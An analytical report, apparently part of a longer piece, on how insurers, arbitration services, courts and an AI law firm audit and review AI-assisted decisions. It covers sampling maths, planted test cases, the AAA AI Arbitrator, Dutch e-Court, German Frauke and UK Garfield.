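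In a pilot at Hollard, another insurer in Australia, AI found errors of this kind. According to iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division*, the company had failed to apply an excess in a few cases and had charged customers an excess it shouldn't have in others. If software wrongly deducts an excess of AUD 100 from a claim for AUD 250, the customer receives AUD 150. An employee who reads only refusals won't see the error, because the claim was paid.

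An insurer could also send every reduced payment to a person, but most policies have an excess, which reduces the payment, so a person would have to review most payments. Exempting ordinary excesses would make the number manageable, but it would also exempt those applied wrongly. Neither kind of review covers customers who give up before a decision, perhaps because the system keeps asking for another photo. Insurers should count these claims as a third outcome and check whether an unusual number of customers give up at the same question.

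### Audit samples

Audit samples can expose errors that routing misses, and they cost little at scale. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen files are all correct is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one error needs to get this down to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds the answer up.

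| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed | Hours at 20 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 4% | 74 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 |

The sample size hardly depends on the total number of claims. An auditor needs about 299 files to detect a fault that affects 1% of claims, whether there are 10,000 claims or a million, whereas the work of reviewing every claim grows with every claim a storm brings. An auditor who spends 20 minutes on each file can also check the weather data directly and phone the customer, which nobody can do in three minutes.

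One error shows that a problem exists, but not how common it is. An auditor would need nearly 1,500 files to estimate an error rate of around 4% to within one percentage point. If auditors notice only half of the errors in the files they read, they will see a fault that affects 1% of files in only 0.5% of them, so they need 598 files to have the same chance of finding it.

Refusals may be few enough to read in full. If the software would refuse 3% of the storm claims, reading all 300 refusals at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. When refusals are few, it is simplest to send every potential rejection to an experienced employee, as Allianz describes, and check a random sample of the payments.

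The auditor also has to ask why each error happened. Suppose that one storm claim in 100 comes from a suburb missing from the weather data. A sample of 299 will probably contain about three of these, and three wrong decisions will seem unrelated unless someone notices that they share a postcode. Allianz says it is working with Anthropic to develop systems that log every decision with its rationale and data source, which could help an auditor trace all three errors to the same gap in the weather data.

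### Planted test cases

An insurer that relies on reviewers also needs to know how many errors they catch, but the dashboards Allianz describes can't measure this. When an employee accepts the software's recommendation, the outcome matches the recommendation even if it is wrong, so perfect agreement could mean either that the software makes no mistakes or that nobody is reading the files.

Even an override rate doesn't show how many of the software's errors reviewers catch. In the basic example, reviewers miss half of the errors. They correct 2% of all decisions and wrongly overturn just under 1%, so the override rate is about 3%. The rate would be almost the same if the software were wrong only 2% of the time and reviewers caught every error but still overturned 1% of the correct decisions.

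Planted test cases can separate the two. Managers mix invented claims into the reviewers' normal work, each with a known right answer and a wrong recommendation attached. If reviewers correct 25 of 50 test cases, their catch rate is around 50%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If one claim in 100 is a test, ten employees who together review 1,400 claims a day will get through 50 tests in four days, with about 1% more work.

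The most useful tests for Nemo would put the error in the underlying file and leave the audit agent's summary looking normal. For example, the weather record might show a storm at an address that the summary lists as unaffected. An employee who approves the refusal in such a test has read only the summary. Tests with errors that are obvious from the summary would be easier than the real job and would make the reviewers look better than they are.

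Managers should tell employees that they use planted cases, remove these cases before any money is paid, and keep them rare. Reviewers who find a planted error in every tenth file may become more suspicious and overturn more correct decisions. Planted cases also test only for mistakes that someone anticipated, so they can't replace random audits. To measure wrongful overrides, a second person can re-examine every override. The basic example would produce about 296 overrides per 10,000 claims.

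If one reviewer misses errors that colleagues catch, training may help. If nearly all of them miss the same error, the summary probably leaves out information they need, or three minutes is too short to find the error.

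## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that administers private dispute resolution, opened the AI Arbitrator, a service for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, without witnesses. Both sides can correct the software's summaries before anyone decides the case. At Allianz, an employee also uses a software-written summary to decide a food claim, but nothing suggests that the customer sees it.

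In arbitration, the parties agree to accept a private decision, called an award, which a court can enforce. The loser usually has very little chance of reopening it, so a mistake the arbitrator misses will probably stand.

These disputes are small only by the standards of the construction industry. Filing a claim costs $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. A $2,500 fee may be reasonable for a subcontractor owed $40,000, but it is ten times the value of a $250 food claim.

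### From filing to award

Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays and files a brief outline of the dispute. The respondent then has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the claimant, and the case goes to the ordinary procedure if the contract already calls for arbitration by the association.

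Next, the claimant submits its arguments, exhibits and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, with 10 business days for each submission. The system summarises what each party has sent, and that party can correct the summary. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both parties can comment.

The software also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, the association removes the arbitrator and the software picks another.

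The American Arbitration Association's main page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*, describes the remaining steps. The human arbitrator edits the system's outline of the key issues, the system analyses them, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties can then ask the arbitrator to fix a clerical or calculation error, but not to reconsider the decision.

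A human arbitrator must sign the award, but under the rules, both sides consent to have the software make a "preliminary decision" when they opt in.

### Learning from past arbitrators

The American Arbitration Association built its AI arbitrator with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number of past cases at about 1,400. The announcement does not describe the labels, which might mark, for example, which sentence in a submission states a claim or whether a draft reaches the right result.

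"Trained" could mean that developers used past awards to change the model itself, or that they left the model alone and gave it relevant texts and detailed instructions. The association mentions a library of legal prompts, and its *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* refers to retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant texts and gives them to the model along with the question. It is unclear whether the awards also changed the model. If the system looks up an old award, an arbitrator could in principle read it and judge whether it fits the new case, but the influence of awards used to change the model is much harder to trace.

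Either method is meant to decide cases as human arbitrators have. An official of the association, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), said that "the system is designed to replicate a human judgment." This could make outcomes more consistent, but it would also reproduce any mistakes that arbitrators commonly make. If arbitrators have tended to undervalue small subcontractors' claims for delay, for example, a system that copied them would do the same, and it would still score as accurate when tested against other past awards.

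The lawyer Omer Er adds in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, that the system may suppress legal arguments that do not appear in the old awards. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, asks which cases the association used and who won them. Outsiders can't easily find out, because arbitration awards are generally confidential.

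### New wording and new kinds of dispute

*AI Arbitrator* (2025), an October flyer from the American Arbitration Association, says that the system "parses claims, analyzes evidence, applies law, and drafts a proposed award." The four-step outline on the 2026 page does not mention the drafted award. In that outline, the system produces "a structured case narrative and analysis," and the arbitrator evaluates the outcome and edits the award. The page also advertises "100% Human Judgment." A reader of the outline alone might conclude that arbitrators now write the awards themselves.

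The American Arbitration Association's page confirms that the AI still drafts a proposed award, so arbitrators don't write awards from scratch. The association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and the February 2026 version both provide for a draft "with brief reasoning." The newer rules add that the arbitrator revises the preliminary decision "as needed," and they give a respondent with a counterclaim one more reply. The central procedure is the same, so only the wording of the page's outline has changed.

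The 2025 flyer mentions the arbitrator's involvement only after the draft, but the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes an arbitrator who confirms the structure before the system begins its legal analysis. The association may have added this step since then, or it may have left it out of a short flyer. Both sets of rules allow the arbitrator to "review or direct the AI as needed," but neither requires this before the draft.

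In May 2026, the law firm Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) still described an expansion beyond construction as planned for later that year. The association has since opened the service to commercial cases decided on documents. It does not mention insurance. A dispute between a company and its insurer might count as commercial, but the service would be too expensive for a household's food claim. The Law360 article predicted that expansion would be difficult because few other fields have a comparable stock of cases decided on documents alone. The association does not explain on its main page what it used to prepare the system for commercial disputes.

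ADR Chambers, a Canadian competitor, is aiming at smaller sums. In August it launched aiADR for "small dollar value disputes," offering decisions for a fixed fee in under two months (ADR Chambers, 2026). The software makes findings and reaches a decision, then a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound. This is a narrower task than deciding the case, because the reasoning can be sound even if the software has misread an invoice.

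### Savings announced before the first case

The association claims that its service is 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper than ordinary documents-only arbitration. The 2026 page attributes these figures to "early results from the AI Arbitrator." However, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the service opened, already gave the same time figure and a cost saving of "35% or greater," which it attributed to "early testing."

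The savings figures could have drawn little on real cases. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the service had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The association has published no count of cases since, so outsiders cannot tell whether the savings have appeared in practice.

The claims about time also conflict. In Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the association projects that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. The claimed cut of 20–25% would only reduce the time to 45 to 60 days.

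Under the rules, a case can finish in 45 days only if the parties file well before their deadlines. The respondent's answer and the three rounds of submissions can take 40 business days, or eight weeks. The award can take another week, and the parties also need time to comment on the summaries. Faster software does not shorten the time allotted to the parties, which is most of the total.

The cost claim is hard to check because the association does not specify which costs it covers. If the claim refers to the $2,500 filing cost, it implies that an ordinary case would cost about $3,850 to $4,550. If it includes lawyers' fees, the saving in dollars could be much larger, but the parties still have to prepare submissions and must now also check summaries.

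### What the parties can and cannot correct

Letting the parties check the summaries is the best feature of the design. They know the facts, have a strong motive to find mistakes, and can point them out before the decision instead of appealing afterwards. None of the insurers' systems described so far is known to offer this check.

Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work, and the contract requires written approval for extras. The subcontractor submits an email in which the site manager wrote "go ahead." If the system's summary describes the email as merely discussing the work, the subcontractor can correct it. But the system may summarise the email accurately and still wrongly conclude in its analysis that the email doesn't count as written approval. The subcontractor never sees that analysis or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can catch the error.

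| Error | Who can notice it in time | Last chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| A summary misstates or omits an exhibit | The parties and the arbitrator | Before the arbitrator signs |
| The analysis misapplies a contract term | The arbitrator | Before the arbitrator signs |
| The award adds up the damages wrongly | The parties and the arbitrator | A request within 10 business days after the award |
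| The system repeats a bias in past awards | The association, by comparing many cases | Before the system handles the next case |

The association could let the parties comment on the analysis too. The losing side would then probably argue the whole case again, which would add time and cost. A narrower right might be enough, such as one page from each side only on points the analysis overlooked. This would have let the subcontractor point to a clause defining "written" to include email.

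The right to correct summaries also favours parties who have the time and skill to use it. A builder without a lawyer may approve a fluent summary without noticing that it leaves out the builder's best argument. And a company with many disputes can learn how the system responds. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator's. Dechert suggests using it to test a party's documents. If only one side rehearses its case this way, that side may win because its case is better presented.

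### The price of reading the whole file

A careful arbitrator could catch the error about the email by reading the contract. The rules require the arbitrator to review the draft award and act diligently, but they don't expressly require anyone to read every exhibit. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association had published no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the submissions.

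The saving may depend partly on the arbitrator not reading the file. A hypothetical ordinary case costs $4,000, made up of $1,000 in administrative fees and 10 hours of an arbitrator's time at $300 an hour, with four hours spent reading, two deciding and four writing. At $2,500, the AI service would be 37.5% cheaper, which fits the association's claim, but after the same administrative fees it would pay for only five hours of the arbitrator's time.

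If revising a draft takes one hour and writing one takes four, the software saves three hours. The arbitrator must save the other two by reading or thinking less. An arbitrator who read the whole file and took as long as before to decide would need seven hours, at a total cost of $3,100. The saving would fall from 37.5% to 22.5%.

The result depends on how the arbitrator divides the time. If reading took six of the 10 hours and writing only two, reading everything in full would reduce the saving to just 7.5%. These numbers are invented because the association doesn't publish arbitrators' hours, but it could easily collect the real ones.

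The parties wouldn't pay for extra hours of review, because the price is fixed. If the arbitrator receives a flat amount per case, a thorough one earns less per hour than one who signs quickly. Michigan's consultants recommended a design with a similar flaw, in which disagreeing with the software took more work than accepting its suggestion.

Most of the time savings would remain, however. An arbitrator could easily fit two more hours of reading into the five business days allowed for the award, unless they had taken on too many cases.

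Reading everything may not be enough if the arbitrator reads the machine's analysis first. An arbitrator who has just seen a confidently worded draft awarding $12,000 may adjust that figure slightly instead of asking whether the right answer is $40,000, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of the related danger of automation bias and of arbitrators becoming "reviewers of algorithmic outputs."

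The arbitrator's role in setting the issues reduces this danger a little, because it gives a person some control over the questions. A better safeguard would be for the arbitrator to read the submissions and write down a provisional result before opening the analysis. The association could then compare the provisional result, the draft and the final award. If arbitrators regularly moved towards the draft, someone would have to check whether the draft was right.

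The American Arbitration Association has not published how often arbitrators revise drafts. Like any override rate, that figure alone would not show how many errors they catch. In its video series *AI Arbitrator*, the association describes evaluating the system for reliability and bias, but the accompanying text gives no results.

### Delegation, reasons and enforcement

Parties choose arbitration because they want a particular kind of person to decide. An arbitrator who lets someone else decide has arguably failed to do the job, and critics say the same of one who lets software decide. The association answers that the parties agreed to a preliminary decision by AI and that a human makes the final one. This is a good answer if the arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and makes the decision, because the parties did not agree to an arbitrator who only signs it.

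The courts have yet to settle how much help an arbitrator may take from AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes LaPaglia v. Valve, in which a man accused an arbitrator from the association of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without ruling on the use of AI, because the case raised no issue of federal law and the sum at stake was below the $75,000 threshold that would otherwise have allowed the court to hear it. Many disputes suited to the AI Arbitrator would also fall below that threshold, which would leave challenges to the state courts.

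The Federal Arbitration Act, the main American law on arbitration, would also make a challenge difficult because it allows courts to overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. Courts generally can't examine the reasoning behind an award. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg he doubted that even an invented legal citation would be enough by itself to overturn one.

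The Law360 article predicts that challenges will focus partly on whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. The rules make a lack of independent judgment very hard to prove. The parties don't see the draft, so they can't tell what the arbitrator changed, and the award may not show how long the arbitrator spent reviewing the draft. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request copies of case documents, but the association may withhold any that it considers privileged or confidential.

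The association could fix this by recording which exhibits the arbitrator opened and what the arbitrator changed, and by giving the record to a court if someone challenged the award. Arbitrators may dislike being monitored, and opening a document doesn't prove that they read it, but the record would still expose the worst cases, such as an arbitrator who opened none of the exhibits.

The law firm Gowling WLG warns that parties may struggle to understand how the system reached its conclusions even though a human reviews the award. The association replies that the system gives explainable recommendations and that the draft cites the record. A losing party can use those citations to check whether the record supports a finding. But the draft was written to justify the software's conclusion, and the arbitrator may have agreed for other reasons or for none. An arbitrator who edits a finished draft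 also loses much of the chance to test the decision by writing out the reasons, since a weak argument often becomes obvious only when someone tries to write it down.

An award may also need to be enforced abroad, which most countries do under a treaty called the New York Convention. Akin Gump explains that the losing party might argue that an award drafted by AI was not "made by arbitrators," as the treaty requires, or that it conflicts with the enforcing country's public policy. French law requires a human arbitrator, according to Gowling WLG. The human signature reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, and they matter little when both companies and their assets are in the same American state.

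In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Under such a ban, courts would still have to decide when help with a draft becomes delegation. Horton thought a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

If the arbitrator misses an error, the association says "accountability" stays with the human. Under the rules, though, neither the arbitrator nor the association can be held liable, so a claimant harmed by a systematic error would have no one to sue for damages. Akin Gump points out that the association's ordinary rules also protect arbitrators, so that protection is not specific to AI. The arrangement is unusual because the same organisation helped develop the software, runs the cases, interprets the rules and is exempt from liability for all of it.

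Companies that can choose another procedure may accept those terms for a cheaper decision. Gorer worries that low-value disputes will go to AI while high-value ones still get full human deliberation. An AI draft and a quick human review may still be an improvement for a subcontractor who would otherwise write off the debt.

This defence depends on a free choice. Under the current rules, a respondent who doesn't want the AI process can insist on ordinary arbitration. But the association expects to extend the service eventually to consumer and employment disputes. If a later version let companies write the AI process into their standard contracts, a customer or worker could lose that choice long before any dispute arose.

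## Small debts and flight delays in the Netherlands, Germany and England

In *The robot judge of e-Court*, de Ruiter (2018) reported after a debate at the University of Amsterdam that most Dutch health insurers had written e-Court, a private online arbitration service, into their standard terms by 2018. This let insurers take claims there when customers did not pay their medical bills on time. In Germany, where passengers bring huge numbers of flight-delay claims, a Frankfurt court has tried a drafting tool for judges. In England, regulators authorised a law firm in 2025 that uses AI to chase small business debts.

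An arbitrator was responsible for the result at e-Court, as a judge is in Frankfurt and a solicitor is in England. Their ability to catch errors depends heavily on whether the defendant replies.

### Unpaid bills at e-Court

Insurers had a financial reason to use e-Court. It charged €85 a case, while the public court charged €476 for claims between €500 and €12,500, according to *Geschillen als handelswaar* (Bauw, 2018), an opinion piece by a Utrecht law professor who is critical of the service. Creditors wanted an enforceable title, the document that allows a bailiff to collect a debt by force.

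After its launch in 2010, e-Court first tried to avoid the courts by having notaries record its decisions in deeds that bailiffs could enforce. The government objected that debtors had not chosen this consciously and freely, and the professional bodies forbade notaries and bailiffs to take part. e-Court then switched to arbitration. In the Netherlands, an arbitrator's ruling becomes enforceable only when a court gives permission.

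Under Dutch law, a consumer bound to arbitration by standard terms had a month to choose the public court instead. A bailiff served a summons. Insurers delivered their claims in bundles to e-Court, which processed them digitally and then asked a court for permission to enforce the rulings.

The Dutch minister for legal protection, Dekker (2018), told parliament in *Vragen van de leden Groothuizen en Pia Dijkstra (beiden D66)* that e-Court had refused to disclose its total number of cases because it considered the figure commercially sensitive. Insurers that used the service had each sent between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017, some of which ended in a settlement. e-Court said 94% of health insurers had the clause, but not all of them used it.

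### What the arbitrators did

Press reports and a report by Dutch social workers' organisations described e-Court's decisions as fully automatic. Members of parliament cited an arbitrator who had reportedly said that he did not check whether the documents were correct, never spoke to the parties and signed rulings without looking at them. The minister, Dekker, did not confirm this. His answers in *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Jasper van Dijk (beiden SP)* (2018) called fully automated decisions without any judge a point of concern and noted that European privacy law generally gives people a right not to be subject to them.

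Bauw, looking from the outside, reached a similar view. As far as he could tell, arbitrators hardly examined the claims, if at all, although consumer law required them to check for unfair contract terms on their own initiative. If he was right, e-Court's human review was nominal, like that of the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed refusals in batches.

Critics of e-Court complained that hundreds of debtors each paid the costs of a case, although software was handling one insurer's claims together. Dekker replied that every case had its own features and needed separate treatment, so separate costs were reasonable. That justifies the fee only if someone did treat each case separately.

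Bauw also doubted that the arbitrators could be independent. e-Court had commercial contracts with the companies that brought the claims, and an arbitrator who rejected too many claims might put a contract at risk. The clause was also one-sided, since an insurer could take a customer to e-Court but a customer could not go there to claim an unpaid reimbursement from the insurer.

e-Court rejected much of this. It told the minister that it did not depend financially on health insurers, that its arbitrators could act independently and that it did no profiling. The case file named the arbitrator, and the summons, the website and the rules all explained the right to go to a public court. It dismissed its critics, in Bauw's account, as a legal establishment trying to push it out of the market.

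A better defence of e-Court is that a debtor who really owed the money stood to gain from a cheaper procedure, because the loser normally pays the winner's costs. The difference between the two fees alone was €391, a lot of money for someone who has failed to pay a €600 bill. The public court also wasn't always as careful as critics assumed. Van Apeldoorn (2020), a bailiff at GGN, a firm that had used e-Court, writes that most judges have tested every consumer claim for unfair terms only since December 2019. The minister had described that test as a duty 20 months earlier.

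### Why debtors stayed silent

De Ruiter reported that such claims were "almost always allowed." The success rate would be high if nearly all the debtors owed the money, as many surely did, but also if wrong claims went through because nobody objected. A later letter from the minister, in Tweede Kamer's *Versterking van de positie van de consument* (2020), describes consumer arbitration as dealing with uncontested claims, a term that can cover several situations.

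Some debtors had nothing to dispute but couldn't pay. e-Court's rules told anyone who wanted to pay in instalments to contact the bailiff, so a debtor could ask for help without answering the claim. e-Court had no legal duty to check whether the insurer had first explored a payment plan.

Others may not have understood what they had received. The father of one debtor, Dennis, told the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer that nothing in the letter suggested they could still get out of it. He also said that e-Court posed as a real judge. The government had complained about that years earlier, when e-Court's website used the Dutch words for "court", "judges" and "judgment". Dekker doubted that the average consumer could foresee the consequences of the choice, or that a month to decide was enough protection even for those who knew about it.

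There was also a dispute about whether debtors got their full month. In one case reported in the press, the bailiff's costs fell due after two weeks and the procedure began after three. e-Court replied that its software made an early start impossible. The two dates in each file would show whether the month had passed, and Dekker said the arbitrator had to check them, because e-Court had no authority over the case until then. An arbitrator who signed without checking would be relying on the software to have prevented an early start.

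A summons sent to an old address would also go unanswered. In principle, bailiffs could look people up in the national population register only for tasks the law assigned to them, and Dekker said that a summons to e-Court was not one. The bailiffs' professional body answered that careful work required checking the register. If bailiffs had followed Dekker's reading without another way to confirm addresses, they would have protected debtors' privacy but left more of them unaware of the claim.

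Since the summons was not an official task, Dekker said, bailiffs also could not charge the debtor for it. Members of parliament put that charge at €133. If one insurer's 20,000 debtors had each paid it, together they would have paid €2.66 million they did not owe. An arbitrator who read all 20,000 files could still have missed such a systematic error.

### How a question stopped the service

A court still had to approve enforcement, which in principle gave debtors who had not responded a second reviewer. The judge had to look for unfair terms, apply the limits on collection costs, and refuse permission if, for example, the debtor had had no chance to be heard. But the law required only a summary check, and judges differed about what that meant. Until shortly before April 2018, e-Court took its rulings mainly to the Overijssel court. Critics alleged that the court's Almelo branch checked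 them only briefly, contrary to national advice. Dekker neither confirmed nor denied this, though he called the differences between judges undesirable.

Outsiders couldn't easily work out how often judges refused, either, because the courts' systems did not record the outcome of these requests.

In April 2018, judges decided to use e-Court's next request to ask the Dutch Supreme Court how thorough the check should be. According to Bauw, e-Court then withdrew all its pending requests, and in November he described the service as idle. Van Apeldoorn instead writes, in a heading, that the judiciary paralysed e-Court. Both accounts can be right, because e-Court's rulings were of little use to creditors without permission to enforce them, so the courts could halt its business without banning it.

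By withdrawing, e-Court also avoided a ruling on its own practice. However, the Supreme Court ruled in November 2019 that private procedures of this kind must respect consumer protection, according to a minister's letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

### Frauke and the flight-delay judgment

Germany had about 125,000 court cases over passengers' flight claims in 2023, 80% more than the year before. These figures are from the German Judges' Association, as cited in a document from the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landtag NRW). The local court in Cologne, where Lufthansa has its registered office, had around 37,300 such cases. A tool that saved its judges 20 minutes per case would free more than 12,400 hours a year, the working time of nearly eight full-time judges at 1,600 hours each.

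Frauke, short for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator" in German, is meant to save this kind of time. It analyses the parties' written submissions, extracts case data and suggests standard passages for the judgment, but the judge decides the case. Mielke and Wolff (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Large Language Models in der Rechtsprechung*, name it among the first tools already built to support German judges.

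Flight claims suit this treatment because the law fixes the sum. Under the EU regulation that governed these cases, a passenger who arrived at least three hours late could claim €250, €400 or €600, mostly depending on the distance. Nobody has to estimate what the harm is worth, unlike in the neck injury claims assessed with Colossus. The judge can decide most of a case from the flight number, the route and the arrival time, and everyone on the same aircraft has nearly the same case.

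Even a flight's arrival time can require interpretation. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice considered a flight that touched down two hours and 58 minutes late and reached its parking position five minutes after that. It ruled that a flight arrives when a door opens and passengers may leave, so the delay exceeded three hours and compensation was due. A program that used the landing time in the airline's submission would have wrongly rejected the claim, even if it read the time correctly.

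Most disputes are about what caused the delay. The airline owes no compensation if extraordinary circumstances, such as a severe storm, caused the delay and taking all reasonable measures would not have prevented it. Suppose a thunderstorm closes Frankfurt airport from 7 to 9 in the morning and an evening flight leaves four hours late. The airline says the aircraft never caught up with its schedule, and the passenger replies that the airline had ten hours to find another. Nobody can settle this from the data alone, so someone has to weigh the airline's evidence about spare aircraft and crew.

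Reusing a passage from an earlier judgment saves time and treats passengers alike if a colleague has already examined the same storm carefully. But if the colleague misread the weather report, the mistake can spread to every claim from that morning. The passage may also not fit the new claim, for example because it concerns a flight at 8 a.m. and the new claim concerns one at 7 p.m.

German judges know about this danger. Oberlandesgericht Bremen's *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), a paper on AI with contributors from several higher regional courts, lists automation bias among the general risks, along with the "default effect", people's tendency to keep whatever option is already selected. It also discusses Article 92 of the German constitution, which entrusts judging to judges. A judge who accepts a suggested passage without thinking about the evening flight may be complying with that article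 only formally.

As a simple safeguard, Frauke could show the passages accepting and rejecting the storm defence side by side, with neither selected, so that the judge would have to choose one.

Frankfurt has tested the program and Brandenburg wanted to join the pilot, according to Landtag NRW. Brandenburg's interest suggests that courts want the help, but it isn't evidence that the program is accurate. Testing the data extraction only requires comparing the extracted data with the files. Testing the suggested passages is harder, because judges would have to decide the same cases with and without them.

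Judges who use Frauke have one advantage over e-Court's arbitrators because the defendant is an airline, with lawyers and a motive to read every line. If the program overstates a delay, the airline is likely to notice. The weaker party is the passenger, who has chosen to sue and so is at least taking part in the case.

### Garfield and the solicitor who answers for it

Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its prices start at £2 for what Law Gazette calls a "polite chaser" letter. It acts only for claimants and can also draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to documents the client receives, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). It guides clients through the small claims process up to trial.

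The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) calls Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it has authorised. Approval took eight months, Law Gazette reported. The regulator checked how the firm would control quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. It also set limits on the software. Garfield may not suggest case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it takes no step that the client has not approved.

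The ban on case law eliminates errors in citing cases, so reviewers don't have to catch them. It probably does clients little harm in an ordinary debt claim, which usually depends on whether the customer ordered the work, received it and paid. It would matter more if the customer raised a legal defence.

The client's approval makes Garfield a human-in-the-loop system, and the client is well placed to catch some errors. A plumber knows what he fitted and what he charged, so he will notice if a letter demands £800 instead of £1,800. He has much less reason to notice an error in his own favour, and he may not know the law on interest.

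The SRA says that named solicitors are responsible for everything Garfield's system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance to protect its clients. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Philip Young, Garfield's founder, as both its head of legal practice and its head of finance and administration.

So the person who answers for the outputs can also change the system, and would find it hard to blame a supplier or a policy. Cigna's doctors and the staff who followed Michigan's logic trees did not have that power. But one person is in charge of both the firm's legal standards and its finances, and thorough checking costs money. The regulator, which promised to monitor the firm closely, is the outside check on that conflict.

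Young told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was watching every document generated in live claims during a staggered launch. He planned to switch to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the system.

At these prices, some change of this kind is almost unavoidable. If a solicitor's time costs £120 an hour, a £2 fee covers one minute of it and leaves nothing for the software. Garfield could read every £2 letter only if it kept volumes low or covered the cost from its other fees.

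How well sampling works depends on what Garfield counts as a risk. A firm naturally thinks first of risks to its client and itself, such as a missed deadline. By that standard, a claim for too much money against someone who never replies looks safe, because the client wins and nobody complains. Samples chosen by following up complaints would miss these cases. Random selection would not exclude them, and the Allianz section shows how many files it requires.

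Early results may also make the system look better than it is. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports Young's figure that 60% of the law firms using Garfield were pursuing their own unpaid bills. These firms can check a claim form themselves, so a record based partly on their approvals would be weaker evidence of how well the plumber's approvals will work.

### When nobody contests the claim

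A court can give a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond. Legal systems differ in how much anyone checks the claim first. In England, a claimant seeking a specified sum can usually file a request once the deadline for a reply has passed, and the court enters judgment without a judge considering the merits. A German judge treats the claimant's factual account as admitted but must still decide whether it justifies the claim in law. Dutch judges must also apply consumer protection law on their own initiative.

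Without these rules, people could avoid their debts by ignoring letters, and a small business could fail while waiting for money that nobody denies it is owed. But when the defendant is absent, the person who knew the facts and had a motive to object does not review the claim.

Suppose the plumber's customer paid £600 of the £1,800 in cash and the plumber forgot to record it. Garfield accurately drafts a claim from the incorrect ledger. The plumber approves it, a solicitor finds nothing wrong with it, and the customer doesn't receive it because he has moved house. The court orders him to pay £600 that he doesn't owe, even though everyone followed the process.

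Suppose a creditor brings 20,000 claims, about what the busiest insurers sent to e-Court in a year, and 3% of them, or 600, are for too much. If one in ten of those debtors objects, 540 wrong claims go unchallenged. If the claimant's own papers reveal the error in half of these, a perfect reviewer who sees only the papers would stop 270, while a reviewer who signs without reading them would stop none.

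The remedy therefore depends on the kind of error, and for some kinds a person reading file after file is a poor one.

| Error in an uncontested claim | Can the claimant's papers reveal it? | What would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest or collection costs above the legal limit | Yes | Software, in every file |
| An unfair term in a standard contract | Yes | One careful reading of the contract |
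| The one-month choice cut short | Yes, if the file records the dates | Software, in every file |
| A payment the creditor never recorded | Usually not | The defendant, or the creditor's bank records |
| A summons sent to an old address | Sometimes | An address check before the claim goes ahead |

The best argument for e-Court's bundles is that they let a judge check carefully for unfair terms. If 20,000 customers signed the same contract, a judge who spends two days on its terms protects all of them, while one who spends a minute on each file will probably never think hard about the terms. Bundling was defensible for that purpose, but it was a bad way to decide whether a particular customer had already paid.

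Someone has to ask about unrecorded payments. Garfield could require a client to check the bank account for part-payments before approving a claim, since a general "approve" button doesn't prompt that check. An English claimant must also sign a statement that the facts are true, and a claimant who knowingly lies in it risks punishment for contempt of court. This gives claimants a reason to answer truthfully, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes.

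An auditor who rereads the same papers will also miss these errors. A useful audit would take a random sample of defendants who did not respond, find a current address or phone number for each, and ask whether they knew about the claim and agreed with the amount. Contacting 300 defendants would take 150 hours at 30 minutes each. Some would not answer and others would deny debts they owe, so the auditor would have to check their replies against payment records. If many had never received the papers, the creditor could check addresses before suing anyone else.

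## American and European laws that require a human decision

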